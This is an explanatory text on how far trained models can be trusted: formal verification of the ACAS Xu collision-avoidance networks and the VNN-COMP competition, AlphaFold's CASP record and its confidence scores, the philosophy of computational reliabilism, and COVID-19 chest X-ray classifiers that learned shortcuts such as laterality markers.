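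### Ten rules for 45 networks

Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (keep the present course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of 45 networks the system uses. Each network has about 13,000 weights and 300 hidden units of the form max(0, z), and all 45 fit into less than 3 megabytes.

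Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. The five inputs vary continuously, so no number of simulations can test every case, and a network could give bad advice in the untested ones. A proof can cover those cases too if somebody first states the rule precisely. That is fairly easy here because every input has a physical meaning, so "near and approaching from the left" can be written as ranges of distance, direction and heading.

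Katz and colleagues wrote down ten rules. Their program, Reluplex, takes a network and a rule and searches for an input that breaks the rule. If it finishes, it has either found one or shown that none exists. The results for four of the rules were:

- When the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict". Two of the ten rules state versions of this, and Reluplex proved each of them on 42 networks, in totals of 7.8 and 3.5 hours.
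- When the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises "strong right". Reluplex proved this for the one network it concerns in 5.4 hours.
- When the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network advises either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which this is false.

The network's output for that input differed from the original table's. Simulations had already suggested the discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would fix it. Reluplex ran out of time while checking another rule, that one of the networks never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.

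### Bounds and cases

The exclusive-or network is small enough that a person can do this kind of proof by hand. It computes y = h1 − 2·h2, where h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). Suppose the rule is that y stays between 0 and 1 whenever both inputs are between 0 and 1. This rule covers infinitely many points besides the four training cases.

The simplest method works out a range for each quantity in turn. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so h1 does too. The sum minus 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h2 lies between 0 and 1. Therefore y lies between 0 − 2·1 = −2 and 2 − 2·0 = 2. These interval bounds are correct but too loose to prove the rule, because they allow combinations of h1 and h2 that cannot occur. For y to reach 2, h1 would have to be 2 while h2 is 0. But h1 is 2 only when both inputs are 1, and then h2 is 1.

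Splitting the inputs into two cases removes the impossible combinations:

- If x1 + x2 ≤ 1, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 + x2, which is between 0 and 1.
- If x1 + x2 ≥ 1, then h2 = x1 + x2 − 1 and y = 2 − (x1 + x2). The sum is between 1 and 2, so y is again between 0 and 1.

Every allowed input falls under one of the cases, so the rule holds for all of them.

The method works because a unit that computes max(0, z) has only two states, outputting either 0 or z. Once every unit's state is known, the whole network is a linear formula, and standard algorithms can check the rule. But each additional unit can double the number of cases. The 300 units of an ACAS Xu network allow up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, too many for any computer to check one by one.

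Reluplex avoids most of the splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, by treating the input and the output of each unit as separate variables. It temporarily allows an output that doesn't match its input, so that h2 might be 0.5 while x1 + x2 − 1 is 0.2. It then corrects the mismatches, and splits a unit into its two states only after correcting that unit five times. Bounds on a unit's input can also make splitting it unnecessary. In the exclusive-or network, h1 needs no split because x1 + x2 is never negative. In the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after they split about 10% of the units, the bounds determined the states of the rest.

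Before Reluplex, tools built to verify neural networks could handle only 10 to 20 hidden units. The general-purpose solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none of eight simple problems on the ACAS Xu networks within four hours each, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each. Reluplex was still slow on the hardest proofs. Proving a rule about distant, slow intruders took 1.5 million splits and 110 hours in total for 41 networks, and attempts on the other four ran out of time.

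Katz and colleagues also proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but no known method quickly finds one, or rules one out, for every network. Whether verification is practical therefore depends on the network and the rule, and people have to find out by trying.

### What later tools can prove

Newer tools start with better bounds, using straight lines above and below each unit's graph instead of a range for each unit. In the exclusive-or network, write s for x1 + x2, which runs from 0 to 2. The graph of h2 = max(0, s − 1) lies below the line s/2 and above the line (s − 1)/2. Since h1 = s, the output is y = s − 2·h2, so y is at least s − s = 0 and at most s − (s − 1) = 1, which proves the rule without any split.

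The tightness of the bound depends on the line chosen. The line at height 0 also lies below the graph of h2, but it gives only y ≤ s, and so y ≤ 2. The tool α,β-CROWN chooses the slopes by gradient ascent, which is closely related to the procedure that trains networks. If the best lines are still too loose, it splits a unit or a range of inputs in two, bounds each half again and discards every half in which the bounds prove the rule. This method, called branch and bound, runs on graphics processors, which can handle many halves at once.

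Researchers have compared such tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Every tool gets the same questions and time limits, and runs on rented machines of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The rule held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The 186 include the questions on which Reluplex had run out of time. Faster hardware explains only part of the improvement. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that nnenum, one of the tools that settled all 186 that year, ran without a graphics processor.

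For larger networks, most of the questions are about robustness, meaning whether a classifier keeps the same answer when every pixel of an image changes by at most a small amount. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN, which won in both years.

| Networks | Weights | Questions settled | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 2026 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 | 2025 |
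| Two CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 2026 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 2025 |

The difficulty of a question depends on more than the number of weights. Some of the VGG-16 questions allowed changes to a single pixel, while others allowed changes to all of them. When the allowed changes are small enough, most units cannot switch state, and a huge network behaves almost like a linear formula. Transformers, the family of networks that includes language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than max(0, z). The people who set the questions for the vision transformers and the CIFAR-100 classifiers also removed those that a simple method could prove, so the two middle rows understate how often a proof succeeds on an ordinary image.

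Image classifiers trained to make such proofs easier provide a less selective test. One classified 85% of 10,000 test images correctly. For 60% of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer was correct and would stay so if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255, which is two steps on the usual brightness scale. It timed out on 14%, after 1,000 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report these figures as evidence that proof is becoming a bottleneck even for networks designed for it.

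Language models are much further from being verified. The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. A language model with 100 billion weights would be more than a million times as large. The network in the competition that comes closest to handling language is a classifier with about 4,000 weights. It sorts sentences by, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence and took the smallest box that contains all of their number lists. The rule requires the classifier to give the right answer everywhere in the box.

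In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these questions, proving 433 and finding counterexamples for 647. The proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers, and a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box. A counterexample doesn't necessarily show a failure on real text either, because it is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence.

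### Shorter proofs from an understanding of the network

The tools described so far make no use of what a network's units mean. Since 2024, some researchers have tried to shorten proofs by first working out how the network solves its task. This could help with the exclusive-or network, for example, because its output depends only on the sum of its two inputs. If each input could take 1,001 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, checking every pair of inputs would need 1,002,001 runs, while checking every possible sum would need only 2,001.

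In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. Brute force would mean running the network on every possible list, and there would be 100 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 99. They instead wrote several proofs, each based on a different amount of understanding of how the network finds the largest number. They found preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs.

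*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general scheme, in which a verifier program takes a network's weights and an explanation of the network, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. If the verifier is sound, a wrong explanation can make the bound too low to be useful but cannot make it false, so the explanation serves as a certificate. A tight bound is also evidence that the explanation is faithful to the network.

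So far the results are modest. The networks of Gross and colleagues had one layer and lacked two standard components of language models. For one part of the network, the researchers could not shorten the proof much, and they report that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight. The main obstacle was that an explanation matches the weights only approximately. The differences follow no pattern a proof could use, so the proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way. A hundred differences of 0.01 each could then add up to 1, although with random signs they would typically total about 0.1. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead. That might work for larger networks, but it would not give a guarantee.

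### Mistakes by the tools, and rounding

A counterexample is easy to check, but when a tool reports that none exists, it usually provides no certificate, so people have to trust it. Such reports are sometimes wrong. One set of questions in the 2025 competition consisted of 50 false rules whose counterexamples were hard to find. According to Kaulen and colleagues, CORA reported 18 of the rules as proved and NeuralSAT reported 12. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its developers had designed the test.

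Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, is largely the work of an AI. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it, and on ACAS Xu its totals match those of the other two tools that settled every case. This track record is decent evidence that the tool is reliable, but it doesn't prove that any particular verdict is correct. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for tools to provide proofs of their positive verdicts, which a separate program could check much as Lean's kernel checks a mathematical proof.

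Another source of error is rounding. A proof normally treats the network's numbers as exact, while computers round after almost every step. In the common double-precision format, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding the last two first gives 0.6. A rule that this sum never exceeds 0.6 is true in exact arithmetic, but whether it holds on a computer depends on the order of addition. Different processors and software libraries add in different orders. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that broke a rule on one machine and obeyed it on another.

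The organisers responded in 2026 by running every counterexample in one fixed software environment. They also stopped counting an input as evidence against a tool that claimed a proof if the input broke the rule only when they allowed an error of up to 0.0001 in the output. As Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, this makes the borderline cases reproducible but doesn't show which answer is correct on other machines.

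Rounding also affects the verification tools. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error regularly and rebuilt its equations when the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues said these steps increase confidence in the results but don't guarantee them. Some newer tools, such as PyRAT, can account for rounding in their bounds. Rounding is unlikely to matter when a rule holds by a wide margin, but a proof that relies on exact arithmetic does not by itself show how wide the margin is.

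### Rules that nobody can write

Even a correct proof covers only the rule that somebody wrote down. For example, the proof that y stays between 0 and 1 does not show that the network computes exclusive-or, because a network that always outputs 0 also obeys that rule.

One of the ACAS Xu rules turned out to be wrong, which no verifier could have detected. Under this rule, "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, 35 broke it. They report that people later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice.

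The ten rules also do not cover whether the aircraft will collide. That depends on how the aircraft responds to the advice, what the intruder does and whether the sensors are right. Katz and colleagues left this question to future work. Some tools, including CORA, can analyse a network together with a mathematical model of the vehicle it steers, but the conclusion then also depends on that model.

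For many tasks, people cannot write down the rule they care about. A network that reads chest X-rays takes pixel brightness values as input, and no single pixel has a medical meaning. A precise rule for which combinations of pixels amount to pneumonia would be a program that recognises pneumonia and, as with handwritten digits, nobody knows how to write it. A rule requiring true answers would be even harder to write, because it would need a formal account of what is true for every question a user might ask.

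People often prove robustness instead of correctness because they can do so without defining the right answer. But if a network misclassifies an image, a proof of robustness around that image shows only that the network gives the same wrong answer for similar images. A network that reports pneumonia on every X-ray is perfectly robust because its answer never changes.

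## How far AlphaFold's record justifies trust in its predictions

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. No short rule gives the shape for every chain, so nobody can prove a shape-predicting network correct the way Katz and colleagues proved rules about ACAS Xu. But experiments can reveal a protein's shape, so people can check predictions one at a time and build a record. AlphaFold, a family of trained models from Google DeepMind, has the best-known such record. Beisbart thinks this record justifies believing that AlphaFold 2's next prediction will be true, or at least an excellent approximation.

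### A contest with hidden answers

Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* uses the example of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. Its chain folds into a pocket around an iron-containing molecule, which lets the iron pick up and release oxygen. Finding such a shape by experiment is expensive and usually involves crystallising the protein and analysing how the crystal scatters X-rays.

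AlphaFold starts from a protein's amino acid sequence. It lines up similar sequences from many organisms and compares them, as The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* explains. Positions that tend to change together across species probably touch in the folded protein. The model also learned from published experimental structures, so a good result on those structures could reflect memorization.

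The CASP contest (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), held every two years since 1994, removes this possibility. The organisers find proteins whose structures experimenters are about to solve and give the sequences to the contestants. In the 2026 round, according to CASP (2026), more than 100 research centres submitted tens of thousands of models. Assessors compare the models with the experimental structures as these become available. Contestants cannot adjust a model to fit the answer, because nobody has the experimental structure when they submit it.

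The main score in CASP averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long. If the four percentages are 70%, 85%, 95% and 100%, the score is 87.5.

AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 in 2020. The Scientist describes this as almost 90% accuracy, compared with at most 60% for earlier systems. Neither number is the chance that a prediction is right. A prediction that scores 87.5 may be excellent for identifying the protein's family but useless for designing a drug if it misplaces the amino acids the drug has to touch. AlphaFold's record of successes therefore depends on what people count as a success.

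### Results since 2020

By the 2024 round, the original task was almost finished. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that contestants missed no fold among the single domains, the compact units that make up a protein chain. Irregular stretches and shape changes caused by a neighbouring chain were still difficult to predict. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) also found almost no room for improvement in predicting the path of the chain, but they list the effects of mutations among the remaining problems.

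Many proteins work together in complexes, and predictions of these are much less dependable. More than 30% of the complexes in the same round were highly challenging, especially those in which an antibody binds its target. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, each team correctly predicted only about a quarter of these difficult complexes. Most teams relied mainly on AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, or an earlier AlphaFold version for complexes. An antibody and its target usually have no long shared evolutionary history, so comparing their sequences reveals less about how they fit together.

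The results of the 2026 round came out at the end of November. Xinhua reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and complexes. Its system runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects among their candidates. These placings rank teams against each other, so a team can come first in a category even if most of its predictions are wrong.

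AlphaFold 3 and its successors also predict where a ligand, a small molecule such as a drug, will bind to a protein. In September 2026, Inc. Russia reported a test on 1,056 structures of proteins with ligands. OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, predicted about a third of them with high accuracy, and a rival, Boltz-2, did so for about 40%. A version of OpenFold3 trained further on 20,167 confidential structures from five drug companies succeeded on more than half. Independent researchers cannot freely test that version, so for now they must rely on the project's own account.

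The number of predictions has grown far beyond what experimenters can check. The public database of AlphaFold 2 predictions has more than 200 million structures, and The Scientist reports that almost two million predicted complexes have been added to it. Biohub (2026), a research organisation with its own prediction model, released an atlas of 1.1 billion predictions. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, has a little over 200,000. Most users will therefore work with a prediction that nobody has compared with an experiment, and will judge its quality mainly by the model's own confidence.

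### Confidence scores and calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, each of which is simply right or wrong:

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 475 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 |

This model is calibrated because it was right on 475 of the 500 predictions it made with 95% confidence, 240 of the 300 it made with 80% confidence, and 100 of the 200 it made with 50% confidence. If only 425 of the first 500 had been right, it would be overconfident, because it would have been right only 85% of the time at 95% confidence.

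Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence score useful. The model is right 815 times in all, so it would still be calibrated if it gave every prediction a score of 81.5%, but nobody could use that score to pick out the good ones. Calibration can also hide differences between groups. Suppose that 400 of the 500 predictions in the first row are for single proteins and 396 of those are right, while the other 100 are for complexes and 79 of those are right. The total is still 475, so the 95% score is accurate for the row as a whole, but only 79% of the predictions for complexes are right.

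The first of AlphaFold's confidence scores, pLDDT, gives each amino acid a number from 0 to 100 that estimates how well the prediction reproduces the distances between that amino acid and its surroundings. Once the true structure is known, anyone can compute the share of these distances that are correct to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms and average the four shares. The pLDDT is a prediction of this average, not a probability that the structure is correct. It is calibrated if, for example, amino acids with a pLDDT of 90 average about 90 when checked. DeepMind labels scores above 90 "very high" confidence and scores below 50 "very low".

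Because pLDDT is local, it can be high throughout a structure whose overall arrangement is wrong. The second score, the predicted aligned error, covers this case. For each pair of positions, it estimates how many ångströms the first would be out of place if the predicted and true structures were aligned at the second. In a protein with two rigid parts joined by a flexible link, the predicted error might be 2 ångströms between positions in the same part and 25 between positions in different parts. The predicted structure shows the two parts at a definite angle, but an error that large means the angle is close to a guess.

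CASP tests such estimates as well as the structures. *Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16* (Fadini, 2025) describes a 2024 challenge in which contestants had to pick the best five models from thousands that a single system had generated.

### Confident predictions that were wrong

In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2024), Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues examined how reliable high-confidence predictions are. They compared predictions with 102 maps from X-ray crystallography, which show the density of electrons in each region of the crystal. A published structure is an interpretation of such a map, made by fitting atoms into it. The researchers used maps made without the published structures, so they could check both the predictions and the published structures against the same data.

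Many predictions matched the maps very well, but the average correlation between prediction and map was 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the published structures. Some predictions had the whole protein bent or its parts at the wrong angle, while others had errors in local detail. About 10% of amino acids with a pLDDT above 90 were more than 2 ångströms out of place.

This matters most when a user needs many amino acids to be right at once. Suppose 15 amino acids line the pocket where a drug should bind, and AlphaFold predicts the position of each with very high confidence. If each had an independent 10% chance of a large error, the chance that none of the 15 had one would be 0.9^15, or about 21%. Errors tend to occur together, so the true chance is probably much higher, but it is hard to say by how much.

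Some of the mismatch between predicted and experimental structures arises because proteins flex and can take slightly different shapes in different crystals. AlphaFold 2 also receives no information about ligands or other surroundings that may alter the shape. A user who wants to know a protein's shape in a particular setting has to allow for these differences as well as for the model's errors. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses and confirming the details by experiment.

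### Altered binding sites

Average accuracy on natural proteins doesn't show what a prediction depends on. Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested for this in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (2025) by changing something that should affect the answer, the method Eigner and colleagues recommend for research results.

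Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models place ATP in its usual pocket. The researchers replaced the amino acids around the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. All four models still put ATP there. They then tried phenylalanine, whose bulky side chain should leave no room for ATP in the pocket. The predictions shifted somewhat but stayed strongly biased towards the original site, and some contained overlapping atoms. The models also kept ATP in the pocket when the replacements had quite different chemical properties.

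These models have to place the ligand somewhere, so putting it in the old pocket does not quite amount to predicting that it binds there. The researchers also did not make the altered proteins in a laboratory, but a prediction with overlapping atoms is physically impossible regardless of what an experiment would show. The most likely explanation is that the models recognised a familiar protein and put ATP where it sits in the many known structures of that family. This gives correct answers for natural proteins, and would score well in a contest made up of them. It becomes dangerous when people use the models to predict the effect of a change, such as whether a mutation will stop a drug from working.

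There is also evidence that such models can predict new interactions correctly. Biohub used its model to design proteins to bind five targets in cancer and immunology, and reports that laboratory tests showed they bound strongly and specifically. The designs had little similarity to sequences in public databases, so the model was probably not repeating a known answer. How far this supports the model's other predictions depends on how many designs failed.

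### What a run of successes can show

If a model fails on each case independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n.

After 300 successes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. A model that failed 1% of the time would have no failures in 300 cases only about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is 0.049. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 cases are too few to establish that. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

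Showing that AlphaFold fails at most once in a million predictions would take three million successful tests with no failures, about 15 times the number of structures in the Protein Data Bank. AlphaFold was trained on many of those structures, so they cannot count as tests. Even a 1% failure rate would mean two million failures among 200 million predictions.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Three hundred successes on close relatives of one protein might provide little more evidence than one success. The calculation also assumes that new cases resemble the tested ones, which no number of successes can establish. CASP includes only proteins whose structures experimenters expect to solve, so its record excludes proteins that resist every experimental method. A model with a good test score can still fail badly on cases that differ from those in the test, as the chest X-ray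 classifiers in the next section did.

Each new version of a model has new weights, so strictly speaking it starts a new track record. AlphaFold 2's successes are some evidence about AlphaFold 3, because the two come from similar methods and data, but those successes aren't part of AlphaFold 3's own record.

It is also hard to choose which cases to count. One prediction can belong to several groups with different success rates, such as AlphaFold predictions, predictions for complexes, and predictions for antibodies with a pLDDT above 90. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism: to say whether a reliable process produced a belief, someone must first specify the process. The near-perfect record on single domains is the wrong one for a biologist to use when judging an antibody prediction.

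### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Juan Durán has developed the fullest case for trusting opaque programs because they are reliable, a view he and Nico Formanek called computational reliabilism. In *Grounds for trust* (2018), they argued that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. Researchers don't need to be able to follow the computation, but they do need reasons to think the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek named four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, tests of whether results survive small changes, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge.

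Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the view to machine learning and sorts the evidence, which he calls reliability indicators, into three types:

- Technical performance includes accuracy, error rates and the handling of data. CASP scores belong here.
- Scientific practice concerns whether the program draws on established theories and concepts, and whether experts in the field helped to build it. AlphaFold's use of evolutionary comparisons is an example.
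- Social assessment is the debate, replication and criticism through which a research community accepts or rejects results. The comparison by Terwilliger and colleagues fits here.

Durán argues that good performance alone does not justify believing a system's outputs. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell convicted or wanted people from everyone else. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how likely a network is to rank a random person from one group above a random person from the other, which Durán misreads as about 95% accuracy. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original result wasn't just overfitting. Durán still argues that no one is justified in believing the network's classifications, because nothing in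 it connects facial features to any theory or evidence about why people commit crimes.

Adler (2005) illustrates a related problem with a factory where 0.3% of the widgets are faulty. Jones inspects them carefully but makes occasional mistakes. Smith plays video games and passes every widget, so he is right 99.7% of the time, more often than Jones. But he will never catch a faulty widget, and his verdict gives no information about whether a particular widget is faulty. AlphaFold is better than Smith because its confidence scores differ from protein to protein and mostly track its errors. But the models resembled Smith when they put ATP into a blocked pocket, because they gave the usual answer even though the case was unusual.

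Durán's version of reliabilism can partly deal with the Smith example. For Durán, reliability is a tendency to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that haven't occurred. Smith is not reliable over any range that includes enough faulty widgets. But on this view a record can't establish reliability by itself, because someone also has to decide which range is appropriate and find evidence about the untested part of it.

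Durán compares the resulting trust to trust in a microscope, which depends on the laws of optics, the observer's skill and a community that can judge what observers report. Duede disputes such comparisons, arguing that deep learning shares features with both instruments and human experts, but that the reasons for trusting either do not apply to it. Biologists have nothing like the laws of optics to explain why AlphaFold's trained weights work.

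Durán concedes that he has no complete answer to how much weight each indicator should get, or what to do when two of them conflict. They do conflict for AlphaFold 3, since its good scores on natural proteins support trusting its predictions, while its results on altered binding sites count against trusting them.

### Rare and hidden errors

Humphreys objected in a 2020 lecture that a few terrible errors can destroy trust in a program even if they hardly change its success rate. Durán illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software failed to store a number that was too large for the space available. The engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked.

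Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies with four conditions under which people can keep, suspend or revise their trust after such an error:

- They should run the program again under similar conditions. If the error does not recur, it may have been bad luck.
- If conditions have changed, they should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program. A face-recognition system tested on bare faces, for example, loses its warrant when people wear masks.
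- If a better indicator of reliability becomes available and undermines the old one, they should adopt it.
- If nobody had thought of the relevant indicator, the expert community can step in and overrule the earlier assessment. Durán's case is a patient whom a program called NarxCare wrongly flagged as misusing drugs, because prescriptions for her pets were listed under her name.

The first condition is of little use for trained models. With the same weights, input and random numbers, a model normally gives the same output every time, so nearly all of its errors will recur. The second is sound advice, but people have to notice that conditions have changed. A mask is easy to see, but nobody has a list of the protein features that matter to AlphaFold, so a user may not realise that a new protein differs from the tested ones in an important way. The third works well for AlphaFold 3, since the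 altered binding sites are a better test than its average score of whether the model responds to chemistry.

Alvarado (2024) raises a similar objection in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, arguing that opacity also affects errors and that features inside a system are indispensable to its reliability. Durán's indicators mostly lie outside the program, but Alvarado thinks people need some knowledge of the inside to have any idea where errors might come from and what they would look like. Durán mentions this critique in the 2026 chapter but does not answer it there. His general position is that persistent errors will eventually lower a program's reliability. That is true of the actual failure rate, but people's estimate of the rate changes only when somebody detects the errors, and for most of the 200 million structures, nobody is going to do the experiment.

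Durán also replies that if people trusted only methods with no risk of serious error, they could trust none, including those they understand. This is a good answer to anyone who would abandon AlphaFold after one bad prediction, but it is less help in deciding which predictions to check.

### Users, stakes and accountability

Alvarado's other challenge is about how a method's reliability can justify a user's belief in its results. A biologist who downloads a predicted structure did not build AlphaFold, run it or take part in CASP. If the developers followed good practice, the structure may be likely to be right, but their practice gives the biologist a reason to believe the prediction only if she knows about that practice and can tell whether it covers her protein.

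Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that reliability is a property of the whole process by which a person forms a belief, including the person. If a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a newcomer concludes that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits looks again. Only the second person's process is reliable, although both saw the same output. Similarly, an AlphaFold user who ignores the predicted aligned error may believe a predicted angle between two parts of a protein that an experienced user would disregard.

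Durán had already written in 2025 that the process includes the setting in which people design, use and maintain the algorithm. Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge this but point out that he doesn't work out the consequences. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) begins to work them out by treating complementarity, where a person and an AI system together do better than either alone, as a further indicator of reliability.

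Schmidt and Blatt's second criticism is that computational reliabilism sets no threshold for how often a process must be right. They think the threshold should rise with the moral stakes. Their main case is a rescue robot that maps radiation for police officers, where a false belief could endanger many people. Under the 3/n rule, a higher threshold requires more tests without a failure. A chemist who uses AlphaFold to choose which experiment to run first can tolerate a failure rate of several per cent, because the experiment will expose the mistake. A team that wanted to skip the experiment and give a drug to patients would need a far lower rate, and no existing record comes close to establishing one.

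High stakes can also call for more than a lower error rate. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) accept that a reliable model can justify a belief without an explanation. For example, an expert bird-watcher may be justified in identifying a flycatcher even though she cannot describe how her brain did it. But they argue that reliability alone does not justify a decision that changes someone's life, such as keeping a prisoner in jail because of a risk score. They say the prisoner must be able to contest the decision, and a person must answer for it. They also want human procedures that can take account of circumstances missing from the model's inputs.

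This objection hardly applies to AlphaFold as biologists mostly use it, because they aren't using a predicted structure to make a decision about a particular person. The objection is largely compatible with Durán's account of belief, but it limits how people may act on the belief. The same paper warns that a reliabilist has to keep checking whether a model still fits the population it is used on.

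Few users can do all this checking themselves. Schmidt and Blatt therefore propose certifiers, independent institutions that assess the system together with its users and vouch for the result. Developers would have to describe to them the main design choices, the known problems and the measures taken against those problems. CASP already does part of this work for structure prediction, although it tests the models and not what biologists conclude from them. CASP also depends on outside money. A forum post by boboviz (2025) relays a report by the news site STAT that Google DeepMind would make a one-time gift to keep CASP going for about a year. A developer that funds its own assessment has a conflict of interest, but the payment cannot improve its score as long as the experimental answers stay hidden until the predictions are submitted.

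## Why chest X-ray classifiers passed their tests for the wrong reason

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many places were short of laboratory tests, and researchers hoped that neural networks could find the disease on chest X-rays. Within months they had described hundreds of these networks, many with reported accuracies of around 90% or more. The developers usually took their test images from the same collections as the training images. This made the test easier than the CASP contest's test of AlphaFold, which uses structures that nobody has published.

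### Positive and negative images from different sources

Many developers trained COVID-19 classifiers on X-rays of patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained new networks using the published methods to find out what networks learn from such data. Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, taken from an online repository of images from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis exactly.

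A network that never reported COVID-19 would be right for 99.6% of these images, so plain accuracy means little here, as it did with Smith, who passed every widget. The researchers instead scored how well a network ranked positive images above negative ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The networks did very well on held-out images, which come from the same sources as the training images but aren't used in training. They lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer problems because the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region. These networks also did well on held-out images and badly on the first collection. The Spanish negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, in different periods, so the two groups still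 differed in more than the disease.

DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks lost as much performance, so excessive complexity was not the cause. The drop also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it. They checked this because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so the images from scientific papers might have shown more obvious disease.

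### Letters, shoulders and chest drains

The networks had learned shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the training data for a reason unrelated to the task. One was the laterality marker, a letter on the X-ray that marks the patient's left or right side. Its style differed between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers of one positive and one negative image and ran the network again. The odds it gave for COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image. The researchers also swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. None of these swaps lowered the odds for the positive image as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the odds for the negative image as much.

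Another shortcut was the patient's position. Shoulders tended to appear at the upper edge of the positive images and slightly lower in the negative ones. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners raised the classifier's predicted odds of a positive result by a factor of about 700.

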